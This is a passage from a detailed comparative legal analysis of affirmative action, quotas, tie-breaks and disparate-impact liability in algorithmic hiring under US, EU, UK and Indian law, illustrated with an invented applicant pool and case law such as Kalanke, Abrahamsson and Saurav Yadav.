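### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, said the Court would have to answer that question sooner or later. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, published its own answer in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The EEOC's chair had requested it.

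The argument begins with incentives. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so an employer that can be liable for the effect alone has a reason to make decisions by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and it also forbids the government to push private employers into doing so. The office concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, but that Title VII can survive if courts read it narrowly, as a way of detecting practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It proposes three limits:

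- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related.
- The person suing must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The person suing must also prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer just as well, including on cost.

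The narrow reading relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court reinterpreted section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Courts had long applied that section to some voting rules and electoral maps because of their results. The Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants to update Title VII in the same way.

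These limits would also protect some bad algorithms. Suppose an employer trains a résumé scorer on supervisors' reviews that underrate women. Predicting supervisors' reviews is a plausible business purpose, so the first limit would probably protect the employer. A rejected woman would then have to prove that a fairer model would work just as well at no greater cost, and she is unlikely to have access to the training data.

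The opinion also criticizes the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which the agency withdrew three weeks later. Those guidelines let an employer consider race or sex in response to a "potential" adverse impact, without evidence that anyone had broken the law. The office objects that *Ricci* requires much stronger evidence and that the guidelines set no end date. It suggests that later decisions may have fatally undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*, but does not say that they are no longer good law.

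The office also says that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and this broader claim may matter most to developers. On that view, a developer who chose between two equally accurate models because one selected more Black applicants would be breaking the law, even before anyone had applied. This is hard to reconcile with what the Court said in *Ricci* about designing a test, or with the office's third limit, under which an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative with less disparity can be evidence of discrimination. An employer offered such a model could be at fault for refusing it, and also for accepting it because it reduces the disparity, which is the reason the law gives for adopting it.

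### The case against the opinion

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the Justice Department offers no evidence that the usual reading pressures employers into racial decisions. They also say it relies on Scalia's solo opinion while ignoring how the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two kinds of liability. They consider *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned the deliberate use of race to draw electoral districts.

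The text of the 1991 Act gives them a strong argument on the first limit. Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that most selection methods are job-related. Congress also said it was restoring the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove*. NWLC (2026), a women's legal advocacy group, similarly accuses the office of ignoring Congress's intent in 1991 and more than fifty years of settled law.

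The office's second limit has more legal support. *Wards Cove* already required proof of a specific cause, Congress left that requirement in place, and the Court stressed it again in *Inclusive Communities*. The office's constitutional concern is weaker against a claim by women like Maria, because the constitutional test is less strict for sex than for race.

The former officials, who are particularly worried about software, call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires works as well for an algorithm as for a paper test. This is a question about validity, which an employer can answer without a quota.

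The opinion doesn't change Title VII or overrule any case. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Applicants can still sue, and courts can reject the opinion's reasoning.

Applicants who claim disparate impact will get much less help from the federal government. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC then told its field offices to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025 and to send complainants letters allowing them to sue. The EEOC also cut the jobs of many statisticians and economists who helped build these cases. One woman sued the agency for closing her case. These changes probably hurt cases about algorithms most, because a single applicant rarely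 has the selection data for everyone else.

### Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines

Besides the four-fifths rule, the Uniform Guidelines set out how an employer can show that a test is valid. The employer can show that scores predict performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first method alone.

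The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency intended to withdraw the interpretive guidance in November 2026, effective January 2027, without public comment. A separate proposal to end the record-keeping rules must go through a comment period. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026.

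OPM, the federal government's personnel office and the successor to another of the four agencies, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

Withdrawing the guidelines would leave private employers with the same liability and less guidance on how to defend themselves. As the National Law Review points out, the statute itself contains both the applicant's claim and the employer's defence. Courts have long accepted the guidelines' methods as a way to prove business necessity, and may continue to because the methods reflect decades of research. Courts, auditors and vendors could also keep using the four-fifths rule out of habit.

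The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2025) strongly opposes withdrawing the guidelines. It warns that without them, court decisions and state rules would leave employers with inconsistent standards. If the government abandons them, SIOP wants a modernised version to replace them. The guidelines have gaps when applied to software, because they are written for a fixed test with a known set of questions, and a vendor may retrain a model several times a year.

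### Colorado's exemption for diversity

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on the use of AI in important decisions. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), its main rule for hiring required developers and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unequal impact as well as unequal treatment. The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

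Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, on grounds of free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued on equal protection grounds that the duty to prevent unequal impact compelled companies to discriminate, and that the exemption authorised them to do so in the name of diversity.

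The first argument is the worry in *Wards Cove* recast as a constitutional objection to a state law. But the law required reasonable care, not equal selection rates. An employer could have tried to comply by testing whether its scores predicted performance and looking for better models.

The Justice Department (2026) described the exemption as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress past discrimination, leaving out the words about expanding a pool. A tool that found more women to invite to apply would have fitted the exemption, but a quota of 8 on a shortlist probably would not, because it divides up an existing pool. The government's objection is stronger against a tool that widened the pool by showing an advertisement only to women. But the exemption would not have protected an employer under Title VII, because a state can't permit what federal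 employment law forbids.

The law changed before the court had to decide this question. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, says the replacement drops the duty of care and the requirement to assess a system's impact, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

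Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that employers will have to tell applicants when software materially influences a decision, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Maria could ask for a person to look at her application again. None of these duties depends on how many women reach the shortlist, so they give an employer almost no reason to adopt a quota. The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law divides liability between the developer and the employer according to fault.

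### State rules and the suit against Workday

Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written disparate-impact liability into state law, and that some have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore have to keep meeting a standard the EEOC has abandoned.

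New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish each group's selection or scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. The city sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a figure of 0.375 can expect questions about it. Under California rules in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias and what it did about the results. Employers in either place have good reason to look for disparities early, when they can still redesign the model without taking a place from any applicant.

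Private lawsuits also put pressure on vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to continue. The judge reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

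A vendor that serves thousands of employers can't easily rely on each one's affirmative action plan, so the suit gives it a reason to find less discriminatory models rather than build in quotas. The June 2026 opinion is of little help to Workday on the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left the separate federal age discrimination law out of its analysis. The wording of that law may give Workday a better argument, since two federal appeals courts outside California have held that it doesn't let job applicants sue for disparate impact.

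Age is also an exception to the usual objection to quotas. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer could therefore reserve shortlist places for people over 40 without breaching that law, although some states also protect younger workers from age discrimination.

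## European Union and United Kingdom law: preference between equally qualified candidates

In the European Union, an employer may be able to prefer a woman over a man who is about equally qualified, provided that national law allows it and someone considers the man's case individually. The employer normally cannot pass over a better-qualified man to meet a quota, so a quota of 8 women in the invented pool would probably be unlawful. Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule. For an algorithm, much depends on how close two scores must be to count as equal, which no court has settled.

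### Equal treatment and its exception

EU law bans direct discrimination (the counterpart of disparate treatment) and indirect discrimination (the counterpart of disparate impact). A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that bases new employees' pay on their previous salaries, which carries an existing pay gap into the next job.

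Maria, the woman in band B, could claim indirect discrimination over the score-only list, and the employer could again reply that the score predicts who is qualified. That reply may succeed even if fewer women are qualified because of earlier inequality, since courts can accept differences in education as a justification. Maria also could not demand a quota. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme to accommodate the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying for it.

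Positive action, as European law calls affirmative action, is an exception that member states may use but are not required to. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them give the under-represented sex "specific advantages" at work. EU directives, which member states must carry out through their own laws, contain similar permissions for sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Weerts and colleagues point out that some national laws extend the permission to private employers and others do not, so the same algorithm could be lawful for a company in one country and unlawful in another.

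### *Kalanke* and *Marschall*: when priority is automatic

The leading cases arose in the German public service. A 1990 law in Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts at a given level. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann, who both worked for the city's parks department, competed to become a section manager. Management proposed Kalanke, but a conciliation board found the two equally qualified and gave Glissmann priority.

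In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that a Bremen rule giving women priority over equally qualified men was unlawful sex discrimination. The exception for positive action covers measures that help women compete on an equal footing, but Bremen's rule guaranteed women "absolute and unconditional priority", which imposed equal representation instead of letting it result from equal opportunity. The German court that referred the case had thought the rule fairly mild, because it reserved no posts and applied only between equally qualified candidates.

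Two years later the Court accepted a very similar rule with one extra clause. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for promotion and lost to a woman with an equal official assessment. State law gave women priority over equally qualified men unless reasons specific to the man tipped the balance his way. The French and British governments objected that this clause was vague and would make no difference in a normal case.

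The Court upheld the rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), provided that every equally qualified man receives an objective assessment that considers all the criteria specific to him. Those criteria must not discriminate against women. Otherwise an employer could cancel the preference by using traditional grounds for promoting men, such as being the household's breadwinner.

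The Court also accepted that employers tend to promote the man when two candidates are equally qualified, partly because they expect women to interrupt their careers or be less flexible about hours. The Court's reason for correcting ties fits a manager choosing from a shortlist quite well, but it is weaker for software that would otherwise settle ties by lottery, because a lottery already gives the woman the same chance as the man. The employer would need to point to a disadvantage elsewhere, such as in its past hiring.

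### *Badeck*: targets, training places and interviews

In 1993 the German state of Hesse passed a more ambitious law. Public departments had to draw up plans with binding two-year targets and normally had to set aside more than half of the vacancies for women in areas where they were under-represented. Forty-six members of the state parliament challenged the law.

Under the targets, a woman took priority only if she and a man were equally qualified, if the target required it, and if no weightier legal reason favoured the man. Hesse listed five groups whose members could be chosen despite this preference, including disabled people, the long-term unemployed and people returning to public service after caring for their families. In *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the priority was not absolute, and left the German court to check that each candidate's personal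 situation was assessed objectively.

The Court also approved how Hesse defined qualifications. Experience gained by caring for relatives counted if it was useful in the job, while part-time work and delays caused by caring could not count against anyone. These rules applied to men too, although they mostly helped women. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for developers, because if a résumé scorer marks people down for career gaps irrelevant to the work, the employer can remove the penalty for everyone. Some women may then move up a band and win places without any preference.

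The Court accepted something much closer to a fixed quota for training. Hesse reserved at least half of the training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, and let men take the places that women did not fill. The Court reasoned that training leads to qualifications, not directly to a job, and that men could still train in the private sector. Hesse's scheme resembles the reserved training places in *Weber*.

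The rule on interviews matters most for a shortlist. Departments had to interview either all the women who met the requirements for the post or at least as many women as men. Suppose the employer in the invented example sets band B as its minimum requirement, so 12 women qualify. It could fill the 20 places with all 12 women and 8 men, or with 10 women and 10 men. Either way, several men in band A would lose interviews to women in band B. If the minimum were band A, only 4 women would qualify, and the score-only list would already comply.

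The Court upheld this rule because an interview gives a woman an additional opportunity without deciding who gets the job. That is probably the best argument in EU law for a quota on a shortlist. But the ruling's scope is unclear, because under Hesse's rule the women only had to meet the requirements, whereas the Court described the rule as applying "where male and female candidates have equal qualifications". If those words limit the ruling, an employer still can't interview a woman in band B in place of a man in band A.

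### *Abrahamsson*: sufficient merit is not enough

A Swedish case later in 2000 concerned a preference for less qualified candidates. Sweden had created 30 professorships to speed up the appointment of women. Universities had to choose a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the gap in qualifications was so large that the choice would no longer be objective.

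The University of Göteborg advertised one of these posts, in hydrospheric science. Its selection board put Leif Anderson first on scientific merit, but recommended a woman, Ms Destouni, after taking the preference into account. When Destouni withdrew, the rector appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had ranked third. Most of the board thought the gap between Fogelqvist and Anderson was considerable.

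The Court of Justice rejected the Swedish rule in *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000). The rule's limit on how much less qualified the preferred candidate could be was too imprecise to restrain the preference, so sex decided between candidates who met the minimum standard. The Court also found the method disproportionate under the treaty, and limiting the rule to a fixed number of posts did not change the outcome. It allowed a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", provided each candidate's situation was assessed objectively.

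The quota of 8 women has the same defect as the Swedish rule. Setting band B as a minimum would ensure that each woman was reasonably qualified. That might help a US employer under *Johnson*, but being reasonably qualified was not enough in *Abrahamsson*.

Weerts and colleagues criticise how such cases measure merit. Fogelqvist was slightly stronger in administration, but the Swedish appeals board gave more weight to science. Women often take on work that counts for less in these assessments, so two candidates may look unequal partly because of what the employer chose to measure. An employer can reconsider those choices when it designs a score, but *Abrahamsson* requires the criteria to be transparent and open to review.

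### The rulings since

Later cases have not relaxed these limits. In *Lommers v Minister van Landbouw, Natuurbeheer en Visserij* (2002), a Dutch ministry reserved subsidised nursery places for female staff, except in emergencies. The Court said that positive action must be appropriate and necessary for its aim and must respect equal treatment as far as possible. It accepted the scheme provided that men bringing up children alone had the same access.

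Two other cases are closer to hiring. In 2003 the EFTA Court, which applies much of EU law to Norway, ruled against academic posts that the University of Oslo had reserved for women. In *Briheche* (2004), the Court of Justice rejected a French rule that exempted widows who had not remarried, but not widowers, from the age limit for a public-service recruitment exam.

Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies principle of equal treatment* reports that in May 2025 the Court stopped Spain from imposing extra conditions on fathers who claimed a pension supplement. *Positive action for women in European Union pension systems* (2026) describes the ruling as confirming a long-standing ban on specific advantages for women in pension systems. Pensions raise different questions from recruitment, but the ruling gives employers no reason to expect the Court to become more permissive about preferences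 in hiring.

The recruitment cases all concern sex. In *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Poe (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the Court would apply the same limits to other characteristics. Poe also disagrees with Weerts and colleagues about whether correcting a biased algorithm is preferential treatment at all.

### How wide can a tie be?

If a correction counts as a preference, it must meet four conditions. The candidates must have nearly equal merit, the preference must not be automatic, someone must assess every candidate individually, and the measure must be proportionate to a real under-representation. Whether the first condition is met depends on how wide a band of scores counts as nearly equal merit.

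In the invented pool, preferring women only within a band leaves the score-only list unchanged, but wider definitions of equality have a large effect. This table assumes that the employer prefers women among all candidates it treats as equal and draws lots among those of the same sex.

| Treated as equal | Women selected | Men selected | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the same band | 4 | 16 | 15 |
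| Everyone in bands A and B | 12 | 8 | 11.7 |
| Every applicant | 20 | 0 | 7 |

The second row has fewer qualified hires because the employer ignores the difference between the bands, not because it prefers women. Men and women in the merged group both average a 58.3% chance of being qualified, so a lottery among all 60 would also select 11.7 qualified people on average. The employer could raise the figure to 13 by taking its 8 men from band A. But it would then be treating band A as better when comparing two men and as equal when comparing a man with a woman, which would be strong evidence that the tie was not genuine.

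A gap between a 75% and a 50% chance is hard to describe as substantially equivalent merit. It is five times the 0.05 margin that Weerts and colleagues offer, though only as an illustration. They also ask whether a court would treat scores of 0.90 and 0.92 as equal. The second decimal place may mean very little if the model is uncertain, but a judge looking at two precise numbers may not realise this.

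As with score bands in the United States, an employer would do best to base the margin on the score's measured error. It should also choose the margin before seeing the applicants, because a margin chosen to let in 8 women would in effect be a quota.

### Software and the individual assessment

A program that selects the woman in every tie closely resembles the rule in *Kalanke*. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the Court would probably strike down fully automatic preferences, and that a human reviewer would have to be able to change the result in practice.

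A developer might try to write the exceptions into the program. Hesse's five groups were general legal categories, and software could check for most of them. But the Court still asked for an assessment of each candidate's personal situation, which may include facts that no form covered. It would be safer for the software to report which candidates are tied and for a person to read their applications, choose between them and record the reasons.

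A wider tie leaves more cases to review and makes it harder to give each one proper attention. If the employer merged bands A and B and then preferred women, 40 of the 48 men in the merged group would miss out. Someone would have to consider whether anything about each of them outweighed the preference, and screening software exists largely to avoid that kind of work. Weerts and colleagues cite critics who also think individual assessment is impractical and can let prejudice back in.

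### Company boards

The EU has made this kind of tie-break compulsory in selecting some company directors. According to the *European equality law review* (2025), Directive 2022/2381 sets large listed companies a target for the under-represented sex of either 40% of non-executive directors or 33% of all directors. Each member state chooses which target applies. The deadline was 30 June 2026.

The directive does not tell a company that misses its target to appoint a less qualified woman. It requires the company to change how it selects candidates:

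1. The company sets clear and neutral criteria before the selection begins.
2. It compares the candidates' qualifications against those criteria at every stage, including shortlisting.
3. If two candidates are equally qualified, it gives priority to the one from the under-represented sex, unless in an exceptional case a weightier legal reason favours the other.
4. If an unsuccessful candidate asks, it discloses the criteria, the comparison and any exceptional reason it relied on.

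If a rejected candidate from the under-represented sex presents facts suggesting that they were as qualified as the chosen candidate, the company has to prove that it followed the rules. Member states must provide penalties for companies that ignore the procedure, but the directive does not penalise a company just for missing the 40% or 33% figure. The directive combines a target with a compulsory tie-break. Member states that already had sufficiently effective measures can suspend the procedure.

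Companies report the make-up of their boards once a year, so complete official figures will lag behind the June deadline. Even good results would not show that the tie-break caused them, because companies can also reach the target by searching more widely or adding seats.

The third step closely follows *Marschall*. An employer that wants to use a tie-break in ordinary hiring could copy the whole procedure, particularly the duty to explain the comparison. An employer would find it difficult to explain a ranking to a rejected candidate if its vendor could not say what the score measured.

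### Using data on ethnicity and health

An employer cannot apply a preference without knowing who belongs to the group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats sex as ordinary personal data, but an employer may use data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation only under a specific exception. One exception is the applicant's explicit consent, though European regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse. Another applies where employment law authorises the use with suitable safeguards.

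A preference for women is therefore easier to operate than one for an ethnic minority, even where equality law permits both. Guessing ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the extra protection also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It makes an exception allowing developers of these systems to use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

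This would let a vendor test whether its model underrates applicants from an ethnic minority and retrain it. It would not by itself let an employer look up an applicant's ethnicity to break a tie, because breaking a tie is a decision about a person rather than a correction to the system.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its hiring rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems, such as employers, and to systems that are not high-risk. An employer should check whether the proposal was adopted, and in what form, before relying on the original date or the wider exception.

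Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets employers use data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to monitor equal opportunity, but that permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. An employer could use monitoring forms to find that its shortlists included few Black applicants, but would need another legal basis to use the same forms to choose between two candidates. The Act has a separate provision for promoting ethnic diversity in senior posts.

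### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Rejecting a job applicant very likely counts as significant.

As Weerts and colleagues explain, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the score plays an important role in what happens next. The case concerned a German credit-scoring company whose scores banks had relied on heavily when deciding whether to lend. After the ruling, an employer has less room to argue that its software only scores people and that a recruiter decides.

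The same reasoning probably applies to a hiring score that determines who reaches the shortlist. In the invented example, a recruiter who reads only the 20 selected applications has made no decision about the other 80. The restriction applies even if the employer selects on score alone, without a quota. If the automated decision also uses ethnicity or health data, the GDPR normally also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

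These rules and the case law on positive action are both reasons to have a person with real authority review the applications. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's restrictions on automated decisions but kept tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data. The Equality Act's conditions on positive action still apply.

### Sections 158 and 159 of the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, has two provisions on positive action. Section 158 covers general measures. The official code of practice, quoted in *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), lists targets, outreach, mentoring, bursaries and reserved places on training courses. To use section 158, an employer must reasonably think that a group is disadvantaged, has different needs or has disproportionately low participation, and the measure must be proportionate.

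Section 159 covers preferences in recruitment and promotion. The employer must reasonably think that people who share a protected characteristic are disadvantaged or under-represented. It may then favour one of them over another candidate, subject to three conditions:

- The favoured candidate is "as qualified as" the other.
- The employer has no policy of treating the group more favourably in recruitment or promotion.
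- The preference is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or increase participation.

The evidence of under-representation can be simple. The code says an employer may look at the profile of its workforce or compare itself with similar employers. It also advises employers to review the measure, because a preference that continues indefinitely may stop being proportionate once it has worked.

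Official guidance says that candidates need equal merit for the job, but not identical qualifications. In its example, a retailer is hiring a trainee fashion buyer and only one applicant has a degree, which is in French. The degree does not make that person the better candidate unless it is relevant to the work. An employer can apply the same test to an algorithm by asking whether the features that explain the difference between two candidates' scores are relevant to the job.

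The condition about policies is a particular problem for software, because a program that automatically puts women first in every tie looks very much like a standing policy of favouring them, even if each tie is genuine. An employer would face less legal risk if it used the program only to identify ties and had a person decide each time whether a preference was justified.

Section 159 probably applies to shortlists too, since it covers more favourable treatment "in connection with recruitment". If so, a British employer could not easily copy Hesse's interview rule for women who met only the minimum requirements. The Equality Act does, however, allow employers to treat disabled people more favourably than others, so an employer can guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum standard.

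### The Cheshire Police case

Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man without a disability, applied to become a constable with Cheshire Police in the 2017–18 recruitment round. Weightmans' *Positive action* describes three stages of selection: an eligibility check, a "sift" with an interview and several exercises, and a final interview. Rix, writing for the law firm Littler, says the final interviewers assessed each candidate against a list of criteria but gave only a pass or a fail. Brightmine's *Positive action* reports that 127 people passed.

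The force considered everyone who passed to be equally qualified and applied positive action when choosing among them. Furlong passed but did not get a job. Comments at the interview had led him to believe he was one of the stronger candidates, and he sued for discrimination.

The Employment Tribunal unanimously upheld Furlong's claims of direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, race and sex. He had accepted that greater diversity was a legitimate aim, but argued that the candidates chosen ahead of him were less well qualified and that the force's method was disproportionate. According to Capsticks' *Employment Tribunal decision on positive action* (2019), the tribunal called the aim laudable but held that the pass/fail approach was not lawful positive action.

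The two sides also disagreed about where to look for under-representation. The force pointed to the make-up of its constables, while Furlong's lawyers wanted to look at who was appointed after the final interview. An employer using an algorithm faces the same choice, because women may be scarce in its workforce even though they do well in its current recruitment. A preference at the shortlist stage is harder to justify if the barrier lies elsewhere, such as in who applies.

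A pass mark in effect puts everyone who passes into one very wide score band, which, like a merger of bands A and B, can hide large differences between them. An employer with scoring software may be in a weaker position than the police were, because its own scores for the applicants contradict its claim that they are equal.

Furlong's case was the first decided on section 159. Other tribunals don't have to follow it, and it didn't set a limit on how far apart candidates can be and still count as equally qualified. Linklaters' *Positive discrimination* reports a later case in which Thames Valley Police moved a minority ethnic sergeant into a detective inspector role without a competitive process, and a tribunal held this unlawful. The force hadn't compared any candidates, so it had no ranking to show that the sergeant was as qualified as the officers who might have applied.

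## Countries whose law requires group quotas or targets

The constitutions of India and South Africa treat measures for disadvantaged groups as part of equality, whereas American, European and British law allows group preferences only as exceptions to the equal treatment of individuals. Employers in India and South Africa therefore have less need to justify having a preference, and lawsuits tend to be about how they apply it. India is the more useful case for algorithmic hiring because its courts have ruled on the selection procedure, including the order in which recruiters fill places.

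### Reserved posts in India

Articles 14 to 18 of India's 1950 Constitution, often called the Equality Code, provide for affirmative action but, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out, contain no formula for carrying it out. Article 16 guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, and one of its clauses lets the state reserve posts for "backward" classes that are under-represented in public service. In *State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas* (1976), most of the Supreme Court's judges treated that clause as a means to equality rather than an exception to it. The clause doesn't require a government to reserve posts, but once a government fixes a percentage, its recruiters must follow it strictly.

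*Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2026) lists the shares of government jobs and university seats that India currently reserves. Scheduled Castes, the groups that Indian society once treated as untouchable, have 15%. Scheduled Tribes, mostly indigenous peoples, have 7.5%, and Other Backward Classes, a broad set of disadvantaged castes, have 27%. Another 10% goes to poorer people outside those groups. The remaining 40.5% of places are open to everyone. In 1992 the Supreme Court limited reservations for backward classes to 50%, but in 2022 it allowed the 10% for poorer people beyond that limit.

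These caste and class reservations are called vertical. Horizontal reservations cut across them and set a minimum within each category for groups such as women or disabled people. Disabled people have 4% of posts nationally. Several states reserve about a third for women, according to Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*

A member of a Scheduled Caste who wins an open post on marks alone does not use up a Scheduled Caste post, because that reservation is vertical. The reservation for women is horizontal, so a woman who wins a post on marks counts towards the minimum for women. If 8 of the 20 places in the invented pool were reserved for women, women would get about 10 places under a vertical reservation and 8 under a horizontal one.

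Recruiters have confused a minimum number of women with extra places reserved for women. In *Rajesh Kumar Daria* (2007), a state commission had 59 open posts and had to fill at least 11 of them with women. The top 59 candidates already included 11 women, so the commission should have selected those 59. Instead, it took the top 48, who included all 11 women, and then added 11 more women. India's Supreme Court held that this was unlawful.

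### *Saurav Yadav* and the older procedure

The main ruling on how caste and sex combine is the Supreme Court of India's *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020). It arose from the recruitment of 41,610 police constables. In a late round, the state filled 188 open posts that it had set aside for women, and the last woman chosen had 274.8928 marks. The state did not select Sonam Tomar, an OBC candidate with 276.5949 marks, or 20 other OBC women who had beaten the cut-off. It replied that OBC women had already filled their minimum within the OBC posts. But it gave open posts to OBC men who beat the men's open cut-off.

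The state was following a procedure that recruiters had drawn from a 1995 judgment, *Anil Kumar Gupta*. Sönmez and Yenmez, two economists, had circulated a criticism of it in 2019, along with a replacement:

1. For the open posts, take the highest-scoring women from all categories until the minimum for women is met.
2. Fill the other open posts with the highest scorers who remain, whatever their sex or category.
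3. In each reserved category, consider only members who don't yet have a post. Take the highest-scoring women until that category's minimum is met.
4. Fill the rest of the category's posts with its highest remaining scorers.

The older procedure differed at the first step, where it excluded women who belonged to reserved categories unless their marks alone would have won them an open post.

This example comes from Sönmez and Yenmez, with invented marks added. It has two open posts, one of which must go to a woman, and one post for a reserved category.

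| Applicant | Marks | Older procedure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no reserved category | 90 | Open post | Open post |
| Man, no reserved category | 85 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man, reserved category | 80 | Reserved post | Reserved post |
| Woman, reserved category | 75 | Rejected | Open post for a woman |
| Woman, no reserved category | 70 | Open post for a woman | Rejected |

Under the older procedure, the woman with 75 marks loses to a woman with 70 who belongs to no disadvantaged caste. The higher scorer could win the post by concealing her caste. But officials can often infer caste from a surname or a diploma, and Sönmez and Yenmez document cases in which officials used it to deny women open posts. They also found 2,067 cases about horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and the state high courts by June 2021.

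The Supreme Court of India rejected the older procedure because it turned the open posts into a quota for people outside the reserved categories. The Court accepted that a reserved post may go to someone with lower marks than a rejected general candidate, but held that an open post may never go to someone with lower marks than a rejected candidate from a reserved category. The state had to offer jobs to every OBC woman who had scored above 274.8928, and the women it had already appointed kept their jobs because there were enough vacancies.

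The Court also endorsed a method from the High Court of Gujarat, which ranks everyone by marks and then, if there are too few women among the open posts, replaces the lowest-ranked men with the next women of any caste. This selects the same people as the economists' procedure. The Court did not order recruiters to use it, but Sönmez and Yenmez prove that they have no alternative when each person belongs to at most one horizontal group. No other procedure meets all four of the Court's requirements:

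- It fills as many of the horizontal minimums as the applicants allow.
- It passes over a higher scorer only when a minimum requires it.
- It leaves no post empty while an eligible applicant remains.
- It gives nobody a reserved post who was entitled to an open one.

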